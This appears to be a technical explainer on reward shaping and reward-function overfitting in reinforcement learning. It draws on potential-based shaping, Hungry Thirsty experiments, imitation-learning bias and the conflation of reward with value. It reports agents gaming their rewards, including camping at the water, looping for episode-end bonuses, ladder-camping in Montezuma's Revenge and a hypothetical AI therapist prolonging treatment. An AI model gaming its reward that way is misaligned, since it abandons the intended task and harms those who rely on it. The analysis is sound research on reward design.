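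The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. The end-of-episode rule could explain this, because all of the potentials are negative until the agent reaches an end state, where the potential becomes zero. A step into lava therefore earns a positive shaping reward. About halfway to the goal, this reward is roughly 0.5, compared with roughly 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Lava is still never the optimal choice, because dying and succeeding bring the same total shaping reward over a whole episode, and only success brings the task's own reward. But an untrained agent learns from individual steps long before it can accurately estimate the total reward of a whole episode.

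### Shaping as a different set of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents that store their values in a table. The first receives potential-based shaping rewards and starts with table entries Q₀(s, a). The second receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both agents go through the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

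The proof compares the error that each agent corrects after its first step, from s to s′:

With shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

With changed starting values: r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can move outside the maximum, which makes the two lines identical. The tables still differ by exactly Φ after the update, so the same argument applies to every later update.

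In the corridor, the first agent starts with zeros, the second starts with the potentials, and both use a learning rate of 1. After a step from cell 1 to cell 2, the first agent's entry rises from 0 to 0.103. The second agent's entry rises by the same amount, from −0.4 to 0.99 × (−0.3) = −0.297.

The agents also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the entries within a state, because adding Φ(s) to every entry for s does not change those comparisons. The usual methods choose actions this way, including ε-greedy, which takes the action with the highest entry except for occasional random moves. Wiewiora's results extend to Sarsa, which the bicycle agent used, and to related algorithms.

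So a potential is a first guess about how good each state is. Q-learning reaches the correct values from any starting guess if it explores enough and reduces its learning rate appropriately, which also explains why the potential doesn't change the optimal policy. But the guess does affect how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that, in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, the time to first find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because the actions the agent tries keep turning out worse than estimated, so it moves on to new ones.

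### Why a good potential can still fail

If shaping adds Φ to the starting values, its effect must depend on those values. Müller and Kudenko (2025) worked out and tested this dependence in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose every entry in the table starts at the same value, Q_init. When the agent first tries an action and receives the shaped reward r′, the update moves the entry towards r′ + γQ_init. The entry rises above its untried neighbours only if:

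r′ > (1 − γ) Q_init

For shaping to guide exploration, steps to a higher potential should pass this test and all others should fail. Whether they do depends on the potential, the task's own reward for an ordinary step, and Q_init.

Müller and Kudenko first tried the potential that should work best, the return that an optimal agent would get from each state. With this potential, every optimal action earns a shaped reward of 0 and every other action earns less. They trained agents on a 25 × 25 grid with the goal in the opposite corner. Agents whose tables started at 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps, even though the shaped rewards were enough to identify the optimal actions in every state.

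At a starting value of 1, even an optimal action looks disappointing, so the agent keeps trying the others. At −1, poor actions can look better than expected, and the agent repeats whichever one it happened to try first. A starting value of 0 led to fast initial progress but took much longer to stabilise, because an untried action looked just as good as one already known to be optimal. A value slightly below 0 solved this. (The paper prints it as 0.01, but its argument requires −0.01.)

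Their remedy leaves the table alone and shifts the potential of every state, except those where an episode ends, by the same amount:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b / (γ − 1)

This adds b to the shaped reward on every step that does not end the episode. Choosing b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r, where r is the task's reward for an ordinary step, cancels the starting values and the ordinary reward in the test. For example, with γ = 0.95, starting values of 1 and r = 0, b is 0.05 and the potential falls by 1. By Wiewiora's equivalence, lowering the potential by 1 is the same as lowering the starting values from 1 to 0.

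They tested the shift on a grid where the agent again had to cross from one corner to the other, with at most 250 steps per episode. The potential was based on the number of steps to the goal, so it was a perfect guide. They used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 and 5% random moves, and averaged five training runs of 250,000 steps for each combination. One version of the task paid 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the other paid −1 on every step. Their formula gives these values of b:

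| Starting value | b when only the goal pays | b when every step costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

When agents were rewarded only for reaching the goal, those with the matching b converged quickly to the optimal policy. With every other b that Müller and Kudenko tried, performance did not improve within the training budget. A shift of 0.05 per step was therefore enough to prevent learning within that budget, although all of these reward functions have the same optimal policy.

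A designer who compares shifts using only tables that start at 0 will therefore choose b = 0, and that reward function will fail for someone whose table starts at 1. If tables start at 1 in most of the learning contexts of interest, the designer has overfit the reward function by Booth and colleagues' definition.

When every step gave a reward of -1, the matching b was again the only value that sped up learning, but the runs either converged very quickly or did not converge at all. With starting values of 0, the formula lowers the potential of ordinary states by 20. The end-of-episode rule then adds those 20 points back on the last step, wherever the agent is when time runs out. Some agents learned to return to the cell where an earlier episode had run out of time and move in and out of it repeatedly. Müller and Kudenko expect longer episodes to help, because the agent would be more likely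 to find the real goal first.

The size of each step in potential also matters. If Φ rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, each correct move in a 25 × 25 grid adds 1/48, or about 0.021. At γ = 0.95, discounting takes away 5% of the new potential. Once Φ passes about 0.4, that loss is larger than the gain, and the agent receives a negative shaping reward for moving towards the goal. Müller and Kudenko avoided this by making the potential grow exponentially. With their base of 32, each correct move in a grid of this size multiplies the potential by about 1.075, which is enough to outweigh the 5% loss everywhere.

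Shifts were also tested with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, whose starting values the designer cannot simply set. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill and receives a reward of −1 per step. The agent solved this task reliably only with shifts of b = 0 and b = 1, and b = 1 did best, in line with the formula. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and receives a reward of 1 per step, shifts of zero or below helped and positive shifts ruined performance.

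Khabibullaev and Dandekar had less success shifting the potential with PPO. On their second task, SimpleCrossing, which has a wall in place of the lava, some agents with the 5 × 5 view and the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. One possible cause was the small positive reward an agent gets for standing still when the potential is negative, which in the corridor would be 0.004 per step in cell 1. They shifted the potential so that standing still gave a small negative reward instead, but the loops remained.

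## How a reward that ignores location can still change the task

A reward function can make one place better than another even if it doesn't depend on location. In Hungry Thirsty, a small grid where an agent must drink in one corner before it can eat in another, the reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. But the agent can quench its thirst only at the water, so if it is rewarded for not being thirsty, the water is the easiest place to keep earning that reward.

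### Why not being thirsty is worth most at the water

An agent that isn't thirsty becomes thirsty after ten steps on average, wherever it is. If it is at the water, it can drink on the next step, so each bout of thirst lasts one step. If it is six steps away, it has to walk back first, so the bout lasts seven. The agent's expected total reward therefore depends on its location, even though the reward for any single step is the same in both places.

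Booth and colleagues acknowledge that leaving location out of the reward limits the opportunities for shaping, and therefore for overfitting, but does not remove them. The designer still sets four numbers, and some settings make the intended task a bad choice for the agent.

The problem comes from rewarding the agent on every step for being in a condition. A potential-based reward would instead reward a change of condition, and it can also ignore location. Suppose the potential is 1 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is. With γ = 0.99, the agent would gain 0.99 when it quenched its thirst, lose 0.01 on each step that it stayed that way, and lose 1 when thirst returned. Waiting at the water would then bring no more shaping reward than any other behaviour, apart from a small term left over at the end of the episode. Booth and colleagues' four numbers cannot express this reward because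 they depend only on the agent's condition after a step, not before it.

### A sensible-looking reward that keeps the agent at the water

The reward function [−1, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1] gives the agent −1 when it is hungry and thirsty, 0.05 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0.1 whenever it has just eaten. This is a sensible ranking of the conditions.

This reward function also passes the filter Booth and colleagues applied before their large experiments. They discarded reward functions that give at least as much for being hungry but not thirsty as for having eaten, because an agent would just stay at the water and drink. Here those rewards are 0.05 and 0.1. All four numbers come from the set of values they tried, so the function should be among the 5,196 they kept.

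Suppose the food and the water are six steps apart. An agent that does the task eats about ten times before it gets thirsty, walks six steps to the water while thirsty, then walks six steps back to the food. Its average reward per step is roughly:

(10 × 0.1 − 6 × 1 + 6 × 0.05) / 22 = −4.7 / 22 ≈ −0.21

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is thirsty on about one step in ten:

0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.055, or about −0.06

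Staying at the water is clearly better under this reward, even though the agent never eats.

Both figures are approximations. The first leaves out the step spent drinking and, more importantly, the chance that thirst returns on the walk back to the food. An agent completes a six-step walk without getting thirsty only 53% of the time. Otherwise it has to return to the water, losing 1 on every step. With these details included, a full cycle takes about 29.5 steps and the average falls to −0.28. The second figure is slightly too low. The agent at the water is thirsty on one step in eleven, so the corrected average is −0.05. Correcting both figures widens the gap between them.

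Over a 200-step episode, ignoring discounting and starting position, an agent that does the task gets a total reward of about −56 and eats about 68 meals, while one that stays at the water gets about −9 and eats nothing.

The agent does better to stay at the water because it would lose more reward by leaving than it would gain. Each meal gives it 0.05 more than standing at the water without thirst, so ten meals add 0.5. Each thirsty step on the way back gives it 1.05 less than standing there, so six steps reduce its total by 6.3. Even if the food were only three steps away, the walk back would reduce the total by 3.15, and staying would still be better.

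### Constants do not matter when every episode has the same length

The agent's best policy is to stay at the water even without a positive reward for standing there hungry. Subtracting 0.1 from all four rewards changes that reward from 0.05 to −0.05 and gives [−1.1, −0.05, 0, 0], where no reward is positive. The best policy stays the same because every episode lasts exactly 200 steps, so the subtraction lowers every policy's undiscounted return by the same 20 points.

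According to Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged if all trajectories from any state have the same length. Fixed-length tasks and tasks that never end meet this condition. Multiplying every reward by a positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any task.

These two facts make location-independent rewards in Hungry Thirsty much easier to interpret. Adding 1 to each number in [−1, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1] and dividing by 1.1 gives approximately [0, 0.95, 1, 1], while the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. The shaped reward gives the agent about 95% as much for not being thirsty as for eating.

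The distance between the food and the water determines how high that share can go before the agent stops eating. For rewards of the form [0, b, 1, 1], the table compares the undiscounted long-run average reward for doing the task with that for staying at the water, allowing for thirst on the walk.

| Steps between food and water | Share of steps with a meal when the agent does the task | Staying at the water pays more if b is above |
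|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53% | 0.81 |
| 6 | 34% | 0.59 |
| 9 | 23% | 0.43 |
| 16 | 10% | 0.20 |

When the food is further away, the agent eats less often, so a smaller reward for not being thirsty is enough to keep it at the water. In the hardest layout of the 6 × 6 grid, where the distance is 16 steps, a reward one fifth the size of the reward for a meal will keep it there. A designer who looks only at an easy layout can therefore choose a reward that works in that layout but changes the task in a harder one.

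One expert in Booth and colleagues' study submitted a reward that ignores location, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. Its optimal policy did the task when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but kept the agent hungry and not thirsty when they were in opposite corners.

The same averages explain the switch. Staying at the water earns 0.45 per step under this reward, however far away the food is. Doing the task earns 0.62 per step when the food is three steps away, the shortest distance in the 4 × 4 grid, but only 0.39 when it is nine steps away, the longest.

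### Constants do matter when the agent can end the episode

In many tasks the agent affects how long an episode lasts, by reaching a goal, falling over or crashing. Adding a constant to every reward then favours some policies over others, as it did in the corridor that ended at the goal. A positive constant is a survival bonus, which encourages the agent to keep the episode going. A negative constant is a time penalty, which encourages it to finish early. Neither constant depends on the agent's location or any other part of its state.

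Whether rewards are above or below zero matters in these tasks because the agent receives nothing after the episode ends. Ending the episode sooner lowers the agent's total reward if the rewards it would have received by continuing are mostly positive, and raises it if they are mostly negative.

In Knox's undiscounted grid example, a reward of 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move has the same flaw as the one-sided bonus in the corridor. Subtracting 1 from every reward gives 0 for moves towards the goal and −1 for the rest, so the agent should now go straight to the goal.

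Knox still considers the second reward misaligned because it counts wrong moves instead of measuring how long the agent takes. It would also mislead the agent if the goal moved or if the designer had misjudged which moves lead there. A reward of −1 on every step until the agent reaches the goal avoids both problems and makes the return equal to minus the time taken.

#### Survival bonuses and time penalties in imitation learning

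The main experimental work on this bias comes from imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. In the adversarial version, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent gets more reward for moves that look like the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the formula for converting the classifier's output, D, into a reward can determine whether the agent does the task. Researchers had previously treated this formula as a detail.

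One common formula, −log(1 − D), never gives a negative reward. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the consequence with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Going from 1 to 2 earns about 0.3, going from 2 to the goal earns about 0.477, and going back from 2 to 1 earns almost nothing because the expert never does it. At γ = 0.99 the returns are:

Expert's route: 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77

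One detour back to state 1: 0.3 + 0.99² × 0.3 + 0.99³ × 0.477 ≈ 1.06

The agent earns more than the expert by going back once, and would earn about 15 by going back and forth forever. The classifier classifies the backward move as wrong, but it cannot penalise the detour because the lowest reward it can give is zero.

Kostrikov and colleagues then trained an agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, without expert demonstrations or an informative reward. The reward came from an untrained classifier that gave 0.5 for every move, so the agent received the same positive reward on every step. It still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's moves. Hopper's score includes a bonus for each step survived, so much of the agent's score may have come from staying upright.

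The same formula failed on tasks where speed mattered. Kostrikov and colleagues used a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the agent trained with the always-positive reward completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour. Always-positive rewards encourage long episodes, which suited Hopper, where longer episodes earn more reward, but not the arm tasks.

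Another formula, log D, is never positive and has the opposite bias. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two problems survival bias and termination bias, and recommends rewards that can take either sign. But Kostrikov and colleagues point out that a classifier can easily spot an untrained agent, so even a formula that allows both signs gives mostly negative rewards early in training. Agents then commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

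They solved this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that ending was no longer automatically worth zero. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

Time penalties are most dangerous when an episode can end in failure as well as success. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that an excessive penalty in such a task can lead the agent to end the episode as quickly as possible without completing the task. The language models that learned to enter the water in Island Navigation behaved like this, although reaching the goal was still the best choice there. With a smaller goal reward or a larger time penalty, entering the water could become optimal for an agent that was unlikely to reach the goal in time.

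#### Constants that preference data cannot reveal

Constants cause a further problem when a program learns the reward function from people's preferences. Typically, people compare two short segments of behaviour, and the program looks for a reward function that gives the preferred segment a higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains why the constant cannot be determined from these comparisons. Adding c to every reward raises each segment's total by c times its length, so the difference between two segments of equal length stays the same. However, the constant can determine whether the agent should finish the task.

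*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a remedy similar to that of Kostrikov and colleagues. The remedy treats the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves, where every further step earns zero reward. Segments that include these steps give the learned rewards a fixed zero point.

Hungry Thirsty avoids these problems because neither eating nor drinking changes the length of an episode. The bias towards the water comes entirely from the differences between the four reward values.

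### A theorem on treating means as ends

An agent in Hungry Thirsty drinks so that it can eat. Rewarding it for not being thirsty treats a means as if it were part of the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that in some environments even a very small reward for a means can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

Their example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1, and the terminal goal has a large reward M. The agent can choose to stay or move:

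- From the common state, moving takes it to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- From the instrumental goal, moving takes it to the terminal goal, and staying keeps it there.
- From the terminal goal, it always returns to the common state.

The designer wants the highest average reward per step, which the agent gets by always moving. If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the agent spends about 100 steps in the common state each round, then one step at each goal. Its average reward is 99/102, or about 0.97. The worst policy is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 on every step.

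Suppose the designer's reward function gives M/20 at the instrumental goal instead of −1. With M = 100, the agent earns 5 per step by staying there and about 1.03 per step by going round. The reward for the terminal goal is 20 times larger, but the agent can collect it only once in about 102 steps.

#### Mixing reward with value

To cover more than this one mistake, Marklund and colleagues define a general error that they call conflation. The value of a state, V\*, measures how much reward an optimal agent can expect from there on, compared with its long-run average. A designer's reward function r̂ conflates the true reward r with value if:

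c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V\*

Here c is a positive number, k is any constant, and β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. The task never ends, so scaling the reward or adding a constant doesn't change which policies are best, and the definition allows for this with c and k.

The table shows these quantities for M = 100 and ε = 0.01, with the common state set to 0 and β = 0.03.

| State | True reward | Value | Reward with 3% conflation |
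|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 1.94 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.97 |

The instrumental goal is almost as valuable as the terminal goal because the agent can reach the terminal goal from it in one step. Mixing in 3% of the instrumental goal's value raises its reward from −1 to 1.94. The agent then earns 1.94 per step by staying there and about 1.00 per step by going round, so it stays. With these values of M and ε, the agent switches to staying when β reaches about 0.02.

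Marklund and colleagues prove in their first theorem that this happens for any degree of conflation β above zero, if M is large enough and ε small enough. Every policy that is optimal under the conflated reward then has a true average reward of −1, the worst possible. The proof, given in an extended version of the paper, requires ε to be below β/3 and M above 9/β². For 3% conflation, ε must be below 0.01 and M above 10,000. These conditions are sufficient but much stricter than necessary, since the table shows the same failure with M = 100.

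Using an optimal agent's expected return as a shaping potential doesn't change the optimal policy, but using it directly as the reward can make the agent wait forever beside the goal.

#### Where the conflation comes from

Designers can introduce this error when they shape a reward by hand, but Marklund and colleagues focus on rewards learned from human choices. They assume that people judge a short segment of behaviour by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. A standard learning method assumes that people count only the rewards. If people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward function.

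This is complete conflation, with β = 1. In the three-state example, it leads to the worst policy at any ε between 0 and 1 if M exceeds a threshold that depends on ε. At ε = 0.01, the threshold is only about 1.01. With longer segments, the method learns a mixture of reward and value instead.

Marklund and colleagues point to a likely case in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on learned rewards for Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely. The agent's behaviour in Private Eye, another game in the study, looks similar, but Marklund and colleagues attribute part of it to a different error, a reward for almost catching a suspect.

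#### How far the theorem applies

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

They illustrate both with a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment may begin with the patient resisting a compulsion for a minute, then build up to longer periods. If the learned reward is given for each short success, the therapist can keep collecting it as long as the patient isn't cured, but gets no more once a cured patient leaves.

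These conditions are intuitive, but nobody has yet proved them sufficient. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version to future work. They also warn that their definition is probably too strict for real tasks, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

Hungry Thirsty illustrates both cautions. A state's value depends on how far the agent is from the food and the water, so a reward that ignores location cannot be an exact mixture of the task reward and value. The environment clearly has the second property, since the agent can stay at the water indefinitely without eating. It has the first property most clearly when the food is far from the water, which is also when the smallest reward for not being thirsty is enough to keep the agent from eating.

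## Experiments that vary the learning algorithm and its settings

Booth and colleagues looked for overfit reward functions in Hungry Thirsty by testing thousands of reward functions while changing one part of the learner at a time. An overfit reward function fails with only some good learners, whereas one that makes staying at the water optimal fails with all of them.

### How the experiments worked

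Booth and colleagues let each of a reward function's four numbers take one of nine values: 0, ±0.05, ±0.1, ±0.5 and ±1. This gives 6,561 combinations. They removed those that obviously favour staying at the water and report that 5,196 remained. (The rule they print would leave 3,996, so either the rule or the count is wrong. This doesn't affect the results for individual reward functions.)

The main experiment trained agents with Q-learning for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps, with a random move 15% of the time. The standard discount factor γ was 0.99 and the standard learning rate α was 0.05. Booth and colleagues changed γ to 0.8 and then 0.5, and separately changed α to 0.25. They trained ten agents on every reward function under the standard settings and each of the three variations, about 208,000 agents in total.

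An agent's score was the total number of training steps on which it was not hungry. Each meal satisfies the agent for one step, so dividing the score by 2,000 gives the average number of meals per episode.

Another experiment on the 6 × 6 grid compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks: A2C, PPO and DDQN, a variant of DQN. These agents trained for 5,000 episodes with γ at 0.99. Training one neural network agent took between 3 and 11 minutes, so testing all 5,196 reward functions with ten agents per algorithm would have taken at least 325 days of computing time. Booth and colleagues instead used 107 reward functions that experts had written in a separate part of the study. All of them encode the task when the food and water are in adjacent corners, but not necessarily in harder layouts.

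Ten agents is a small sample because each one gets a random layout, and some layouts allow far more meals than others. Booth and colleagues therefore repeated the most striking Q-learning comparisons with 1,000 new agents per setting, and one comparison between neural network algorithms with 30.

### Rewards that work in one setting and fail in another

Booth and colleagues' most basic hypothesis was that a reward function can be effective in one learning context and ineffective in another. For each comparison of settings, they picked the three reward functions whose scores differed most and trained the new agents on them. The table gives the results, converted to average meals per episode.

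| Reward function | Worse setting | Meals | Better setting | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, 0.5, −0.5] | γ = 0.99 | 2.6 | γ = 0.5 | 46.7 |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | γ = 0.5 | 5.0 | γ = 0.99 | 49.6 |
| [−0.5, −0.5, −0.1, −0.05] | γ = 0.99 | 4.3 | γ = 0.5 | 48.1 |
| [−1, −0.5, 1, 0] | γ = 0.99 | 10.7 | γ = 0.8 | 26.6 |
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | γ = 0.99 | 6.3 | γ = 0.8 | 47.1 |
| [−0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.1] | γ = 0.99 | 11.2 | γ = 0.8 | 47.9 |
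| [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | α = 0.25 | 13.8 | α = 0.05 | 38.9 |
| [−1, −0.1, −0.1, 1] | α = 0.25 | 11.3 | α = 0.05 | 30.7 |
| [−0.1, −0.5, −1, 1] | α = 0.25 | 15.8 | α = 0.05 | 37.8 |

The 90% intervals extend about 3.8 meals either side of these averages, and the intervals within each pair don't overlap. These nine reward functions were extreme cases picked from thousands, so some of the original gaps were probably luck. That selection can't explain the gaps in the new runs, which show that changing one numerical setting of the learner can turn a good reward function into a very bad one.

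The comparison between neural network algorithms is less precise. In the original ten runs, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] led to 46 meals per episode with DDQN and almost none with A2C. In the 30 new runs, the averages were about 28 and 3. The difference is still statistically significant but roughly half its original size. Such a drop is expected when researchers pick the largest gap from noisy results and measure it again.

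### The best reward in each setting

Booth and colleagues also hypothesised that the best reward function in one context can be suboptimal in another. In the original ten-agent runs, a different reward function came first in every Q-learning setting they compared. They then trained 1,000 new agents on each of the leading reward functions and compared each setting's winner with the top three from another setting. The winner did better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

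The two exceptions matter more than this count suggests. Both involve [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the winner at the standard settings.

| Setting | Winner of the ten-agent search | Its meals in the re-run | Meals with [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, α = 0.05 | [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| γ = 0.8, α = 0.05 | [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | 43.8 | 53.6 |
| γ = 0.5, α = 0.05 | [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 49.4 | 50.3 |
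| γ = 0.99, α = 0.25 | [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 38.3 | 26.9 |

At γ = 0.8, this reward function clearly beat the original winner, and at γ = 0.5 it did at least as well. Those two winners had probably been lucky in their ten runs. One reward function worked well with all three discount factors, so the re-runs don't show that a designer needs a different one for each.

The best reward function changed with the learning rate, α. At α = 0.05, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] averaged 49.0 meals and [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] averaged 43.7. At α = 0.25, the first averaged 26.9 meals and the second, which was the best at that rate, averaged 38.3. If both learning rates are equally likely to be used, the first reward function averages 38.0 meals and the second 41.0. A designer who tested only α = 0.05 would have picked the first and so overfitted the reward function, by the formal definition.

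Booth and colleagues also compared algorithms, and the best of the 107 reward functions differed in five of the six pairs of algorithms. The exception was PPO and A2C, which both did best with the task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1]. These comparisons had only ten agents per reward function, so some of the best reward functions may again have ranked first by chance.

### How far the rankings agree

The most worrying hypothesis was that a reward function's success in one context is a poor predictor of its success in another. To test this, Booth and colleagues ranked all the reward functions in each context and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of reward functions. τ is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they agree on half.

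| Contexts compared | Reward functions | τ | Approximate share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| α = 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
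| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

Booth and colleagues treated values between −0.1 and 0.1 as uncorrelated and values up to 0.2 as weakly correlated. By that standard, only the results for PPO and A2C supported the idea that a reward function that works well with one learner also works well with another. Taken at face value, these results suggest that knowing which of two reward functions worked better at γ = 0.99 barely helps predict which will work better at γ = 0.5.

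However, random variation also lowers τ. If two reward functions are about equally good, a comparison using ten agents for each and random layouts will often rank them in the wrong order. Running the same context twice and correlating the two rankings would measure this effect. A correlation of 0.9 would mean that the values in the table reflect real changes between contexts, while a correlation of only 0.2 would mean that much of the disagreement is noise. Booth and colleagues don't report this check, and their re-runs cover only the extreme cases and the top-ranked reward functions.

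The published p-value for a τ of 0.04 is 0.07, but with 5,196 reward functions and few ties it should be far below 0.01. The correlation is tiny either way, but the calculation may have used a different number of reward functions than stated.

The evidence is therefore strong that overfitting to a learner can happen in this environment, and weaker on how common it is.

### Why changing the learner changes the result

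Booth and colleagues measured these differences but mostly did not test what caused them. The explanations below are inferences from their results, the rules of the environment, and how the algorithms work.

#### Distant food can become worthless

The reward function [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] gives a hungry agent −0.05 per step when it is thirsty and −0.1 when it isn't. Drinking therefore makes the agent slightly worse off until it eats.

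Suppose an agent is at the water and the food is five steps away, the shortest distance in the 6 × 6 grid. At γ = 0.99, drinking and walking to the food adds about 0.23 in penalties, and the meals that follow are worth about 3.1. At γ = 0.5, the extra penalties are about 0.09 and the meals are worth about 0.01, because discounting halves the value of food with every step. The agent's best policy is then never to drink, which means it can't eat. This is true even when the food is only three steps away.

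At γ = 0.5, this reward function no longer encodes the task, so comparisons between discount factors can confuse overfitting with a misspecified reward. Comparisons between learning rates avoid this problem because the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

#### Large penalties can prolong exploration

Discounting can't explain most of the failures in the first table, because five of the six failures in the discount comparisons were at γ = 0.99, where distant food keeps most of its value. Two reward functions from the re-runs suggest another cause:

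- [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] led to 49.0 meals per episode at γ = 0.99.
- [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1] led to 8.8 in the same setting, although it was among the three best at γ = 0.5 in the original search.

Doubling every value in the first reward function and subtracting 0.9 gives the second. Both are versions of the task metric, and because every episode has the same length, they have the same optimal policies. But agents ate more than five times as often with the first.

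The likely cause is the table's starting values, as in Müller and Kudenko's experiments. Entries that start near zero are far too high when almost every step gives a reward of −1, so the agent keeps switching between actions until the entries fall close to their true values.

A simplified calculation shows how long that could take. If every step gave a reward of −1 and all entries fell together, they would settle at −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 at γ = 0.99 and −2 at γ = 0.5. Each update closes a fraction α(1 − γ) of the remaining gap. With α = 0.05, an entry needs about 1,390 updates to get halfway at γ = 0.99, but only 27 at γ = 0.5. The 6 × 6 grid has 864 entries, so 400,000 training steps update each entry only 463 times on average.

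Training Hungry Thirsty agents on [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1] with lower starting values would test the explanation directly. If it is right, much of the gap should disappear.

#### The size of rewards matters more for neural networks

Q-learning with a table that starts at exactly zero can't have the problem that Booth and colleagues suspected, in which large rewards combine with a high learning rate. Doubling every reward doubles every entry in the table, so the agent makes the same choices.

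A high learning rate can still hurt learning because thirst is random. At α = 0.25, the last 8 updates determine about 90% of an entry's value, compared with the last 45 at α = 0.05, so a few unlucky walks can make a good action look bad. This may be why the failures at α = 0.25 include two reward functions that penalise thirst heavily, although the experiments don't isolate this effect.

Reward size can matter directly in algorithms that use neural networks because it affects how strongly the network changes and how much the agent explores. For example, the reward function [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] led to about 60 meals per episode with Q-learning but only 12 with A2C. This function is again the task metric with different numbers, and A2C did better with the plain version, [0, 0, 1, 1], than with any of the other 106 reward functions. These results are consistent with a problem of scale, but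 a proper test would need to change only the scale.

#### A subgoal reward can help one learner and trap another

The reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] gives the agent 0.2 on every step that it is hungry but not thirsty. This encourages it to find the water, but also to stay there.

DDQN agents often got past this stage, while A2C agents rarely ate. One possible reason is that A2C learns from its most recent 20 steps. If the agent spends those steps drinking, it becomes more likely to drink again and has fewer chances to discover food. DDQN learns repeatedly from a store of 5,000 past steps, so a rare meal can influence it for longer. The reward function may also account for some of the failures because, by the averages calculated earlier for different distances, staying at the water is the better policy in the hardest 6 × 6 layout.

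A learner can get stuck on a shortcut even when the intended task would earn more reward. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which PPO agents received rewards for satisfying simulated needs. When the researchers added an easy action that reset those needs, the agents learned to use it and stopped solving the task, although solving it would still have earned them more.

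### Slow learning and wrong behaviour can get the same score

Booth and colleagues define overfitting by how well trained policies perform, but in their experiments they add up performance across all training episodes. An agent that eats nothing for 1,200 episodes and then eats 50 meals in each of the remaining 800 gets the same score, 40,000, as an agent that eats 20 meals in every episode.

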